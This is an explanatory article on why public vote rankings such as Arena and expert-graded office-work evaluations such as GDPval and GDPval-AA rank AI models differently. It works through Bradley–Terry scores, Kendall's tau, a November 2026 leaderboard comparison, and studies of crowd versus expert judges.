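# Public preference rankings and expert-graded work evaluations of AI models: why they diverge

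## How public votes and professional graders rank AI models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Recent models also write code, read files and build documents. Many tests of these models use questions with known answers, but two other kinds of ranking rely on people's judgement. In a preference arena, visitors to a public website compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In an expert-graded evaluation, people who work in an occupation judge deliverables, which are finished pieces of work from that occupation, such as reports, spreadsheets or slide decks.

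Arena, the largest platform for ranking AI models by public vote, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. GDPval is an expert-graded evaluation that OpenAI published in September 2025. The two rank the leading models in different orders, which some people read as a sign that public approval is diverging from what experts value. Whether they are right depends largely on how each ranking is produced.

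### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types a request on any subject, such as a recipe, a bug in some code or a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena sends the request to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of votes from 2023 and 2024, the platform chooses the two models and adjusts how often each model appears as it adds new models and retires old ones. The visitor can ask both models further questions before voting for Model A, for Model B, for a tie or to reject both answers as bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

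In the landlord case, one answer might be a short, polite letter and the other a longer one with headings and a paragraph on tenants' rights. Arena's *How It Works* asks voters only to "decide which answer best fits your needs". If the paragraph on rights is wrong, a voter who knows housing law may notice, but another may prefer the longer letter because it includes that paragraph.

Arena counts only blind votes in its public ranking. People can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not affect the ranking, and neither do votes cast after seeing the models' names. The site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Some are unreleased versions that companies put on the site under codenames for testing. Arena describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Many are presumably experts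 in something, but anyone can vote without being an expert.

This openness lets the site collect many votes. The public log that Chen and colleagues analysed holds 1,799,991 votes from April 2023 to August 2024, or about 3,800 a day.

### From votes to scores

Ranking models takes more than counting votes, because no model faces every other model equally often and some face stronger opponents. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post from the research group that started the site, used Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and move up or down after each game. Arena has since switched to the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which takes all the votes together and finds the set of scores that best accounts for them. A model's result is called its Arena score.

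The Bradley–Terry model ties the difference between two scores to an expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

If model A has a score of 1500 and model B has a score of 1400, the exponent is (1400 − 1500) / 400 = −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 / (1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. Voters who prefer one of the two answers should therefore pick A's about 64 times in 100. With a 10-point lead, the figure is about 51. It rises to 57 with a 50-point lead and 91 with a 400-point lead.

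Fitting the scores means working backwards from votes to score differences. If A and B were the only two models and A won 640 of 1,000 decisive votes, A's score would have to be 100 points higher than B's to match the result. With many models, no set of scores will match every pairing exactly, so the procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This also puts models that were never compared directly on one scale. If A scores 100 points above B, and B scores 100 above C, the formula gives A a 200-point lead over C and an expected win rate of 76 per cent.

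Two features of this arithmetic matter for any comparison with expert grades. The formula contains only a difference between scores. Add 1,000 points to every model and each expected win rate stays where it was, which means that an Arena score carries no information about whether an answer was any good in absolute terms. A field of uniformly bad models would still produce a tidy ladder. (The "both are bad" button does let voters record an absolute verdict. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, on pairs of models whose versions never changed, about 17 per cent took it.)

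Each model also gets a single score. A model that people love for poems and dislike for tax questions ends up somewhere in between, depending on how many visitors asked for poems. Arena partly addresses this by keeping separate leaderboards for some uses, including web development, search and documents. It also applies style control, a statistical correction for the effect of length and formatting on votes. According to the FAQ, Arena uses Bradley–Terry partly because such corrections are easy to add.

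### One GDPval task

OpenAI started with the economy when it built GDPval, which is named after gross domestic product. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes how they took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output and looked within each for the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by importance and similar ratings, were digital. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all 44 occupations, which include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also concierges, pharmacists, private detectives and police supervisors.

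People from those occupations wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience in the job and had 14 on average, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Most of them live in the United States, Britain or Canada. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable that the professional produced. Other reviewers checked each task five times on average and sent it back for changes. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI made 220 of them public, five per occupation, and the paper's expert-graded results come from those 220.

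Patwardhan and colleagues report that a task takes an experienced professional 7 hours on average, based on the task writers' own estimates, which reviewers checked. The paper's cost analysis uses a similar mean of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours), but one of its tables gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 for the public tasks. Those tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and a few very long ones pull up the mean.

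One of the public tasks on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page comes from an audio and video technician. A band is on tour, and each venue needs to know in advance how to set up the stage. The request lists five musicians and their needs. The two lead singers wear in-ear monitors but also want loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer sings, uses no earpiece, and needs a loudspeaker at the 10 o'clock position. The bass player sometimes plays an accordion or an acoustic guitar, and each of those needs its own connection box. The technician or model must produce a one-page stage plan as a landscape PDF, with icons for the equipment and numbered lists of inputs and outputs along the top. The loudspeakers must be numbered counterclockwise from the right of the stage.

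Once the model has produced its plan, a second technician, in the same occupation as the task's writer, receives the request, any reference files, and two unlabelled plans, one by the model and one by the human professional. The grader decides which plan better meets the request, or judges them equally good, and writes down the reasons. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. For the stage plan, the grader would have to trace every microphone and loudspeaker through both lists, because the crew at the venue couldn't work from a drawing that put the guitar amplifier on the wrong side, however good it looked.

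Patwardhan and colleagues note that professional graders often consider structure, style, format and appearance in addition to correctness, so appearance can influence both professional grades and Arena votes. The blinding is also imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left the files' contents unchanged, and some models have recognisable habits. xAI's Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name in its work.

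To get a stable result, OpenAI had each model attempt every public task three times and gave each attempt to three graders. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so ranking one model takes roughly a year of one professional's working time.

The result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders find the model's deliverable as good as or better than the human expert's. A model with 35 wins, 12 ties and 53 losses in 100 comparisons has a win-or-tie rate of 47 per cent and a plain win rate of 35 per cent. The two are easy to confuse, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the public GDPval leaderboard carries both. The win-or-tie rate counts every tie in favour of the side it describes, so the human professionals in this example have a rate of 65 per cent, and the two sides'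 rates add up to more than 100 per cent. The choice of measure can also change which of two models ranks higher. Over 100 comparisons each, a model with 40 wins and 5 ties has a higher win rate than one with 30 wins and 20 ties, but a lower win-or-tie rate.

### GDPval-AA, where models do the grading

A year of professional time per model is a lot when new models come out every few weeks. OpenAI built an automated grader, an AI model that predicts which deliverable an expert would choose, but considers it less reliable than the experts and does not replace them with it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, built a ranking called GDPval-AA that relies on model graders and uses the 220 public tasks.

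Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure for the current version, 2.1. Every model works as an agent, meaning that it acts in steps and can use tools. It gets a sealed-off computer with the reference files on it, and up to six tools for searching the web, fetching a page, viewing an image, running code, submitting its work and giving up on the task. It has at most 250 turns, each consisting of one message from the model and any tool calls it makes. Nobody answers questions during the task, so if the request is unclear, the model has to make an assumption and write it down.

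Next, the system pairs two deliverables that different models produced for the same task, labels them A and B at random, and passes them to a model grader. It draws one grader for each comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The grader receives the request, the reference files and both deliverables, with documents converted into text and page images. Tasks with sound or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it can process both directly.

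Early comparisons spread each model across many tasks and opponents. Later ones concentrate on models with similar ratings, since those matches add the most information. The results then go into a statistical fit like the one Arena uses. Artificial Analysis calls this fit Bradley–Terry in one place and Crowd-BT in another. Crowd-BT is a variant that also estimates how reliable the judges are. To anchor the scale, the company assigns a rating of 1600 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its highest reasoning setting. A GDPval-AA rating of 1700 is therefore not equivalent to an Arena score of 1700.

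GDPval-AA takes its requests from professionals but uses models instead of human experts to grade the answers. It also leaves out the human expert's deliverable, so its ranking can place one model above another but cannot show whether either does the job as well as a person would. How well it substitutes for expert grading depends on how closely the model graders agree with human experts.

### What separates the rankings

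| | Arena | GDPval | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Any visitor to the site | A professional from the same occupation | One of three AI models |
| What is asked | Whatever the visitor types | A work request, often with reference files | The 220 public GDPval requests |
| What the model produces | Usually an answer in a chat | A finished deliverable | A finished deliverable, made with tools over many steps |
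| Time to judge | Up to the visitor | Over an hour on average | No human time |
| Comparison against | Another model's answer | A human expert's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
| Result | A score on a relative scale | A win-or-tie rate | A rating on a relative scale |

The two evaluations differ in almost every row of the table, so a difference in a model's rank could have several causes. If a model comes third on Arena and first on GDPval, the professionals may have better judgement than the public. The model may just as well be good at building spreadsheets, which hardly matters in a short chat, or at following long instructions, when most Arena visitors type a single line. Arena voters also judge answers to their own requests and know what they wanted, while GDPval graders judge answers to someone else's. This is why a GDPval request has to spell everything out, and why the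 model gets one attempt with no follow-up questions.

In GDPval-AA, a model judges the work, rather than the person who asked for it. A disagreement between Arena and GDPval-AA could therefore come from the public voters, the tasks, or the model graders.

### Measuring the disagreement

The rank gap is the difference between a model's rank in a preference arena and its rank in an expert-graded evaluation, within a stated set of models. An example with four invented models shows how it works.

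| Model | Place in the preference arena | Place in the expert-graded evaluation | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Beech | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Elm | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the four models have a gap between their two ranks because Ash dropped two places, which moved Beech and Cedar up one place each.

Kendall's tau condenses the agreement between two whole rankings into one number. The method is to go through every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Four models make six pairs. The rankings disagree about Ash and Beech and about Ash and Cedar, and they agree about the other four pairs. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

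tau = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Unrelated rankings have a tau near 0 on average, but with only four models, a single result can be far from 0 by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, 9 agree with the arena's order at least as well as the order in the table does, so chance alone would produce a tau of 0.33 or higher more than a third of the time.

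The choice of models matters even more, which is why the definition includes the words "over a stated set". Without Ash, the other three models are in the same order in both rankings, so tau rises to 1. If all four stay and we add six weak models that both rankings place at the bottom in the same order, there are 45 pairs, still with only two disagreements, and tau is 0.91. The rankings still disagree as before about the top four, the models people actually choose between. Tau can therefore be high over a long list even when the rankings disagree about which model is best, and a low tau over a few leading models may reflect a couple of near-ties.

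Near-ties are common. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in November 2026, the ratings of the top fifteen entries had margins of error of ±18 to ±27 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with a 20-point lead is expected to win 53 of 100 comparisons, and two models that close could easily swap places in a repeat of the test. Such a swap affects tau as much as a reversal between models 200 points apart.

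## The two rankings compared in November 2026

In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in Arena's overall text ranking but fourteenth in GDPval-AA v2.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third in GDPval-AA but twenty-seventh in Arena's ranking.

The Arena figures below come from the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), which reports the ranking every week with error margins. They match the scores on Arena's leaderboard page (2026). IT之家 lists the top ten and any Chinese models down to about thirtieth place. Six of the listed models are also in the top fifteen of Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA ranking.

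| Model | Developer | Arena place | Arena score | GDPval-AA place | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1 | 1527 ± 10 | 14 | 1733 ± 24 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 4 | 1512 ± 6 | 8 | 1770 ± 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 5 | 1507 ± 6 | 1 | 1866 ± 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8 | 1502 ± 8 | 6 | 1830 ± 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 9 | 1502 ± 5 | 9 | 1767 ± 18 |
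| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 27 | 1483 ± 8 | 3 | 1856 ± 27 |

The GDPval-AA ranks make some gaps look wider than they are. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer, and Artificial Analysis gives each setting its own row. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore holds both first and fifth place. Four of the thirteen rows above Gemini 4 Carbon are second entries for models already listed, so if each model counted once, Carbon would be tenth instead of fourteenth.

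### Counting the pairs

The six models make 15 pairs. Carbon leads the other five on Arena but trails them all in GDPval-AA, so the rankings disagree on those five pairs. Muse Wonder leads the remaining four models on Arena, but in GDPval-AA it leads only Fable 5.1, by just three points, which adds one agreement and three disagreements. Opus 5.5 leads both Fable models and Kimi in both rankings, which adds three agreements. Each Fable model leads Kimi on Arena but trails it in GDPval-AA, which adds two disagreements. The two Fable models have the same Arena score, so that pair counts as neither.

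tau = (4 − 10) / 15 = −0.4

The tie makes little difference. Arena lists Fable 5.2 just above Fable 5.1, and counting that as an agreement gives −0.33.

Six models are too few for a tau of −0.4 to be strong evidence on its own. If GDPval-AA had ranked the six in random order, tau would be −0.4 or lower about 18% of the time. The result also depends heavily on two models. Tau is −0.3 without Kimi, −0.1 without Carbon, and 0.17 with both removed.

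Even confusing two model names can change tau. Muse Wonder Full ranks second in GDPval-AA, with a rating of 1857. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added Muse Wonder Full to its agent and web-development boards in October, but the entry near the top of the text ranking is Muse Wonder, without "Full". Treating the two as the same model would give a tau of −0.13.

The result is the same for another week, 16–22 November. IT之家 reported the same order of the six models, with the same tie, so tau against the same GDPval-AA ratings is again −0.4. However, very small score changes can move a model's place. Kimi K3.1 Pro was twenty-ninth that week and rose two places by gaining a single point.

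### Error margins and effort settings

The six models' scores are close together, so some of the reversals could be noise. A strict check keeps only the pairs whose error margins do not overlap in either ranking. This excludes Carbon and Muse Wonder, for example, because on Arena Carbon's score could be as low as 1517 and Muse Wonder's as high as 1518.

Five pairs survive:

- Carbon and Opus 5.5
- Carbon and Fable 5.2
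- Carbon and Kimi
- Muse Wonder and Kimi
- Fable 5.1 and Kimi

The two rankings order all five pairs differently, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the main reversals, although each pair includes Carbon or Kimi. Sampling error could explain much of the remaining disagreement, such as the order of Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5 on Arena, where they are five points apart.

The margins cover only some of the uncertainty. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 220 tasks once per model, whereas OpenAI's original study ran each task three times per model. On Arena, Carbon's margin is ±10 because it had only 4,255 votes, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes and a margin of ±3.

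The two rankings also do not always use the same effort setting for a model. Opus 5.5's Arena score is for "High", but its GDPval-AA rating of 1866 is for "Max". Carbon runs at "High" in both rankings, and Muse Wonder and the two Fable models run at "Max" in both. Kimi runs at "Max" on Arena, but its GDPval-AA row lists no setting.

Going from "Xhigh" to "Max" raises the GDPval-AA rating of Fable 5.1 by 26 points, Opus 5.5 by 30, Fable 5.2 by 77 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 96. Opus 5.5 is rated 1836 at "Xhigh". If its rating at "High" is no better, it would fall behind Kimi, and tau for the six models would be between −0.53 and −0.67, depending on how far it falls. Matching the settings would probably increase the disagreement between the two rankings.

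### What the differences mean in wins

Tau ignores the size of each lead, but the Bradley–Terry formula shows how much is at stake in each ranking:

- Arena, highest to lowest of the six: 1527 − 1483 = 44 points, an expected win rate of about 56 per cent
- GDPval-AA, highest to lowest of the six: 1866 − 1733 = 133 points, an expected win rate of about 68 per cent

On Arena, then, the best of the six beats the worst only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The sharpest reversal is between Carbon and Kimi. Of every 100 Arena voters who prefer one of their two answers, about 56 should choose Carbon's. In GDPval-AA, Carbon's deliverable should win about 33 times in 100. (If Artificial Analysis fits its ratings with Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges, the actual verdicts would be somewhat closer to even.)

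Careless or random votes pull every win rate on Arena towards 50 per cent, so the narrower spread there doesn't prove that the models' chat answers are nearly equal in quality. If half of all voters chose at random, a model that the other half preferred 68 per cent of the time would win only 59 per cent overall. Short requests could also narrow the spread, since most good models can answer an easy question well.

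The difference between first and twenty-seventh place on Arena is small enough that price or speed may be more important to someone choosing a chat assistant. The difference on GDPval-AA matters more than the one on Arena, at least for anyone whose work resembles the GDPval-AA tasks.

### Adding weaker and older models

The six models are in the comparison because they are near the top of a list, and that alone tends to weaken a correlation. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it is a much weaker predictor of scoring among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. The six models are within 44 points of each other on Arena, whose full ranking covers 427 models. Carbon is 222 points above IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, which scores 1305 and is not at the bottom. When models are as close as these six, modest differences in what the two rankings measure can easily outweigh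 differences in general ability.

Three weaker models show how much this matters. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout are all outside the top fifteen on Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA v2.1, and therefore below all six models in the table. Arena also ranks them well below the six, with Gemma 4 31B at 84th and Llama 4 Scout at 270th. Artificial Analysis tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Arena has the May and August 2024 versions at 236th and 251st.

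Each added model forms six pairs with the original ones, and the rankings agree on all of them. There are now 22 agreements, 10 disagreements, one tie, and three pairs among the added models. If the rankings disagree on all three of those pairs, tau over the nine models is (22 − 13) / 36 = 0.25. If they agree on all three, it is (25 − 10) / 36 = 0.42. Either way, adding three weak models turns the correlation from negative to positive, and adding more would probably raise it further.

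This doesn't make −0.4 wrong. Both rankings evidently separate a leading model from one that is two years old, but someone choosing among the leaders would not seriously consider Llama 4 Scout.

Requiring a high place in both lists can also hide disagreement, because it leaves out models that do very well in only one. Gemini 4 Argon is second on Arena but absent from GDPval-AA's top fifteen, so it is not among the six. If its GDPval-AA rating is below theirs, including it would lower the original tau from −0.4 to −0.48. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is fourth on GDPval-AA but is left out because it is outside Arena's top fifteen.

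### Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8

All ten disagreements among the six models are between models from different companies. One possible explanation is that each company gives its models a recognisable manner, which voters and graders respond to differently. Two Anthropic models released a few months apart differ less in manner, so comparing them helps test this explanation.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks above the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena. In the ranking for 23–29 November 2026, IT之家 lists Opus 4.6 seventh with 1503 points and Opus 4.8 thirtieth with 1482, both at the "High" effort setting. The 21-point lead gives Opus 4.6 an expected win rate of 53 per cent against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also trails the version of Opus 4.6 that Arena lists without an effort setting, which has 1496 points.

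GDPval-AA reverses this order, ranking Opus 4.8 above Opus 4.6. On 5 February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1606 for Opus 4.6, nearly 150 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 28 May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 1890 for Opus 4.8. Both ratings come from the first version of the test, which has since changed. The 284-point difference implies that Opus 4.8 would win about 84 per cent of comparisons with Opus 4.6.

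| Ranking | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 23–29 November 2026 | 1503 | 1482 |
| GDPval-AA, first version | 1606 (5 February 2026) | 1890 (28 May 2026) |
| GDPval-AA v2 | no rating | 1638 (16 June 2026) |

The bottom row shows why the benchmark version matters. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced GDPval-AA v2, which set human performance at 1000 points, added a rotating panel of model graders and raised the turn limit from 100 to 250. The rating of Opus 4.8 fell from 1890 to 1638, though the model had not changed. Comparing the new rating with the February rating of Opus 4.6 would give Opus 4.8 a lead of 32 points instead of 284. The older scores are still the ones to use for this pair, as Opus 4.6 has no score in the company's current overall index either, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6*.

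The 84 per cent is still approximate. VentureBeat reported that the company froze each model's rating at the time of its evaluation, so the two ratings date from different months and were probably based on different sets of opponents. But a 284-point lead is large enough that the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Arena result is less secure because the two models collected their votes under different conditions. Arena added Opus 4.6 to the text ranking in February and Opus 4.8 in June. Since March, it had been turning 10 per cent of single-model chats into blind comparisons between two random models, and on 12 May it began counting those votes. These chats bring longer and harder requests, with more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.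 It corrected for both biases. Some of the votes for Opus 4.6 therefore come from an earlier mix of requests, on which Opus 4.8 was never compared. It is unclear whether this helped the older model, but it could matter because the difference is only 21 points.

If the Arena order is right, a company can make a model much better at producing deliverables while its chat answers become slightly less popular. IT之家 describes Opus 4.8 as built mainly for agentic coding and multi-step reasoning, which would fit. But this is only one pair of models, and another Anthropic pair is in the same order in both rankings. Claude Fable 5 was 180 points ahead of Opus 4.8 in GDPval-AA v2 in June and 22 points ahead on Arena in November.

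### Arena scores and benchmark averages

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares Arena with a different kind of test over a wider range of ability. The study tested 60 models on 44 standard tasks, or benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice medical questions to summarising news articles. Most of the tasks had known answers, and an AI model graded the 19 that required written responses. Thirteen of the models also had Arena scores.

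For those thirteen models, the average benchmark score and the Arena score had a Spearman's rho of about 0.86. Rho measures correlation by how far each model's place differs between two rankings and, like tau, runs from 1 to −1. The six November models have a rho of about −0.49 between Arena and GDPval-AA, so the contrast is not caused by using different formulas.

The figure is most likely high because the models varied so widely. The 60 ranged from open models with as few as 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the leading commercial systems of the time. When models differ that much, almost any sensible test will put them in roughly the same order. The sample of thirteen is also small, so by a standard approximation the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.

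Maimon and colleagues read the result differently, noting that a few tasks account for most of the agreement. One of them, HotpotQA-FullWiki, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, had a correlation of about 0.97 with Arena scores by itself. They conclude that Arena voters mostly reward this kind of question answering. That seems too strong, because the highest correlation among 44 tasks, measured on only thirteen models, will be high partly by luck, and a task can correlate with Arena scores simply because better models do better at both.

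The paper's finer breakdown is more useful for understanding the rank gap. It reduces the 44 tasks to eight skills, using a statistical method that groups tasks on which the same models tend to do well. The average of the eight had a correlation of 0.73 with Arena scores. Among the individual skills, general language understanding and specialist factual knowledge were associated with high Arena scores, but exactness with numbers and sources, and graduate-level reasoning, were only weakly related to them. Two models with almost equal Arena scores, 1322 and 1316, had very different skill profiles.

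An accountant would presumably check a spreadsheet for exactness first. If Arena scores are a weak measure of exactness, they could follow general ability closely over a wide range and still rank the best few models differently from a test of office work. The study's benchmarks are not expert-graded deliverables, however, so its results make this explanation plausible but do not test it.

### Three changes at once

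Arena and GDPval-AA use different judges, tasks and outputs, so comparing their leaderboards cannot show which of these differences causes the rankings to diverge, however many models are included.

Several things could explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro overtakes Gemini 4 Carbon. Kimi may be better at building spreadsheets and slide decks, visitors may find its chat answers dull, or the model graders may score its page layouts highly. Grader bias towards models from the same maker is less likely here, since Google has a model on the grading panel and Moonshot AI does not.

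To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to change either the judges or the work, but not both. Arena's visitors could judge the same two stage plans that an audio technician graded, or technicians could vote on ordinary chat answers about stage equipment. If the technicians also preferred Carbon's chat answers, the reversal would have more to do with the work than with who judges it.

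## Separating who judges from what is judged

Several studies have changed only the judges by asking two groups of people to assess the same pairs of answers. Changing only the work is harder, but Arena runs separate leaderboards for web pages, agent sessions and difficult questions, and the public still votes on most of them.

### Crowd workers and experts on the same answers

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Four people judged each pair: two crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and two experts who had passed a screening. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the dataset to measure how much the choice of judges matters.

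The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 per cent of the items, so about half the dataset has no clear expert view to compare with the crowd's. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups still reached different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and on the other 14.4 per cent one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

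Items on which both pairs agree are probably easier than most, so Jha treats 9.2 per cent as a minimum. Across the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on how split votes are settled, and is lowest when every split counts as a tie.

Although crowd workers and experts disagree on individual comparisons, they rank the six models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 1), because disagreements can cancel out. Suppose the groups name opposite winners in 92 of 1,000 comparisons between two models. If the crowd favours the first model in 48 of those cases and the second in 44, the first model's win rate is only 0.4 percentage points higher with the crowd than with the experts. The order changes only if the disagreements favour one model by more than the gap between the two.

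Jha found the same pattern in 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, an older set of 80 test questions. The two groups were the benchmark's authors and a panel of recruited experts, whom *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes as mostly graduate students. The groups differed on 30.5 per cent of items and named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent, but again ranked six models identically.

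Both MT-Bench groups were skilled, yet they contradicted each other about as often as crowd workers and experts did in MultiPref. Much of the MultiPref disagreement may therefore have little to do with expertise, since any two pairs of people might disagree nearly as often. MultiPref had only two experts per item, so there is no second pair of experts to compare with the first.

### Rank changes on longer leaderboards

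Experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that the choice of judges doesn't matter. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two adjacent models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so if the shifts follow a normal distribution, models 4.3 points apart have a 5 per cent chance of swapping, and models 0.8 points apart have a 38 per cent chance.

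Jha used this to estimate what would happen on longer leaderboards, with the models spread evenly over the same range of win rates.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

A longer list has smaller gaps between models and more neighbouring pairs that could swap. With ten models, each of the nine neighbouring pairs has about a 20 per cent chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap is about 1 − 0.801⁹, or 0.86.

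Jha checked the first row by repeatedly drawing random samples of the real comparisons, and at least one model changed place in 28 per cent of them. The calculation assumes even spacing, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the apparent close match is misleading. Jha's formula gives the closest pair alone a 38 per cent chance of swapping, so the chance for the whole list cannot be 28 per cent. Applying the formula to all five real gaps gives about 61 per cent. The exact probabilities are doubtful, although crowded lists are clearly easier to disturb. Arena's top ten in late November 2026 lay within 26 points of each other, which is less than four percentage points of expected win rate.

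A change in rank can also be trivial. Jha's assumptions imply that about 13 of the 190 pairs on the 20-model list would reverse. Some change in rank is almost certain, but tau would still average about 0.86, far above the −0.4 between Arena and GDPval-AA for the six leading models.

### Where model graders stand

Jha also gave 2,500 of the MultiPref comparisons to each of three model graders, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. On the items where each grader gave the same verdict whichever answer it saw first, all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over all items, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three are compatible with zero.

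The graders were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of items, depending on the grader.

If the graders behind GDPval-AA lean the same way, its ranking is closer to public taste than a ranking by professionals would be, and the leaderboards may understate the gap between the public and professionals. But the GDPval-AA graders may lean differently, because they are commercial models judging finished documents, while Jha's were open models that ran on a single workstation and judged chat answers.

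### Expert checks of public votes

For a 2024 paper, LMSYS, which founded Arena, ran an early check on the site's votes. It asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge 160 battles from each of two model pairings. The students did not know which model wrote which answer. They looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against | Arena users | First expert | Second expert |
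|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Users agreed with an expert on 73 to 83 per cent of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other on 79 to 90 per cent. LMSYS attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

If all models make errors that are equally easy to miss, the better model's lead shrinks but the order stays the same, as in the table. But a model whose errors are unusually convincing would rise in the ranking. The 2024 check could hardly have detected such a rise, because GPT-4 Turbo was so far ahead of both opponents that no plausible group of judges would have reversed the order.

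*VisionArena* (2024), which describes a public arena for questions about images, covers more models. Four PhD students rejudged 516 of the arena's battles, about five for each pair of models. The ranking from their verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the public ranking. With so few battles per pair, chance must account for some of the shortfall from 1. On a smaller set, excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72 per cent of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77 per cent.

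Surge AI reports a much worse result, having disagreed with 52 per cent of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. (Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.) Surge AI concludes that voters skim for a couple of seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence.

The cake pan vote was plainly wrong, but the 52 per cent disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI sells expert labels, so it gains if customers distrust free public votes. It also doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If every vote chose one of the two answers, Arena's voters did slightly worse than chance by Surge AI's standard, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 check. If ties and "both are bad" votes were included, 48 per cent agreement is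 about how often two MultiPref experts agreed with each other.

### Arenas where researchers vote

Some arenas use the same kind of vote but recruit experts. On SciArena, people ask questions about the scientific literature, and two models answer from the same retrieved passages. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 20,832 votes on a leaderboard updated to January 2026. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. A second researcher from a similar field gave the same verdict 82 per cent of the time, and researchers who saw an item again after two weeks or more repeated their verdict 94 per cent of the time.

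SciArena's voters also treat citations differently from the public. Citations that supported the text helped an answer win, and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it by about the same amount. On Search Arena, a public site for answers with web sources, both kinds helped almost equally. This is good evidence that researchers notice when citations don't support the text and that many public voters miss it, although the questions on the two sites also differ.

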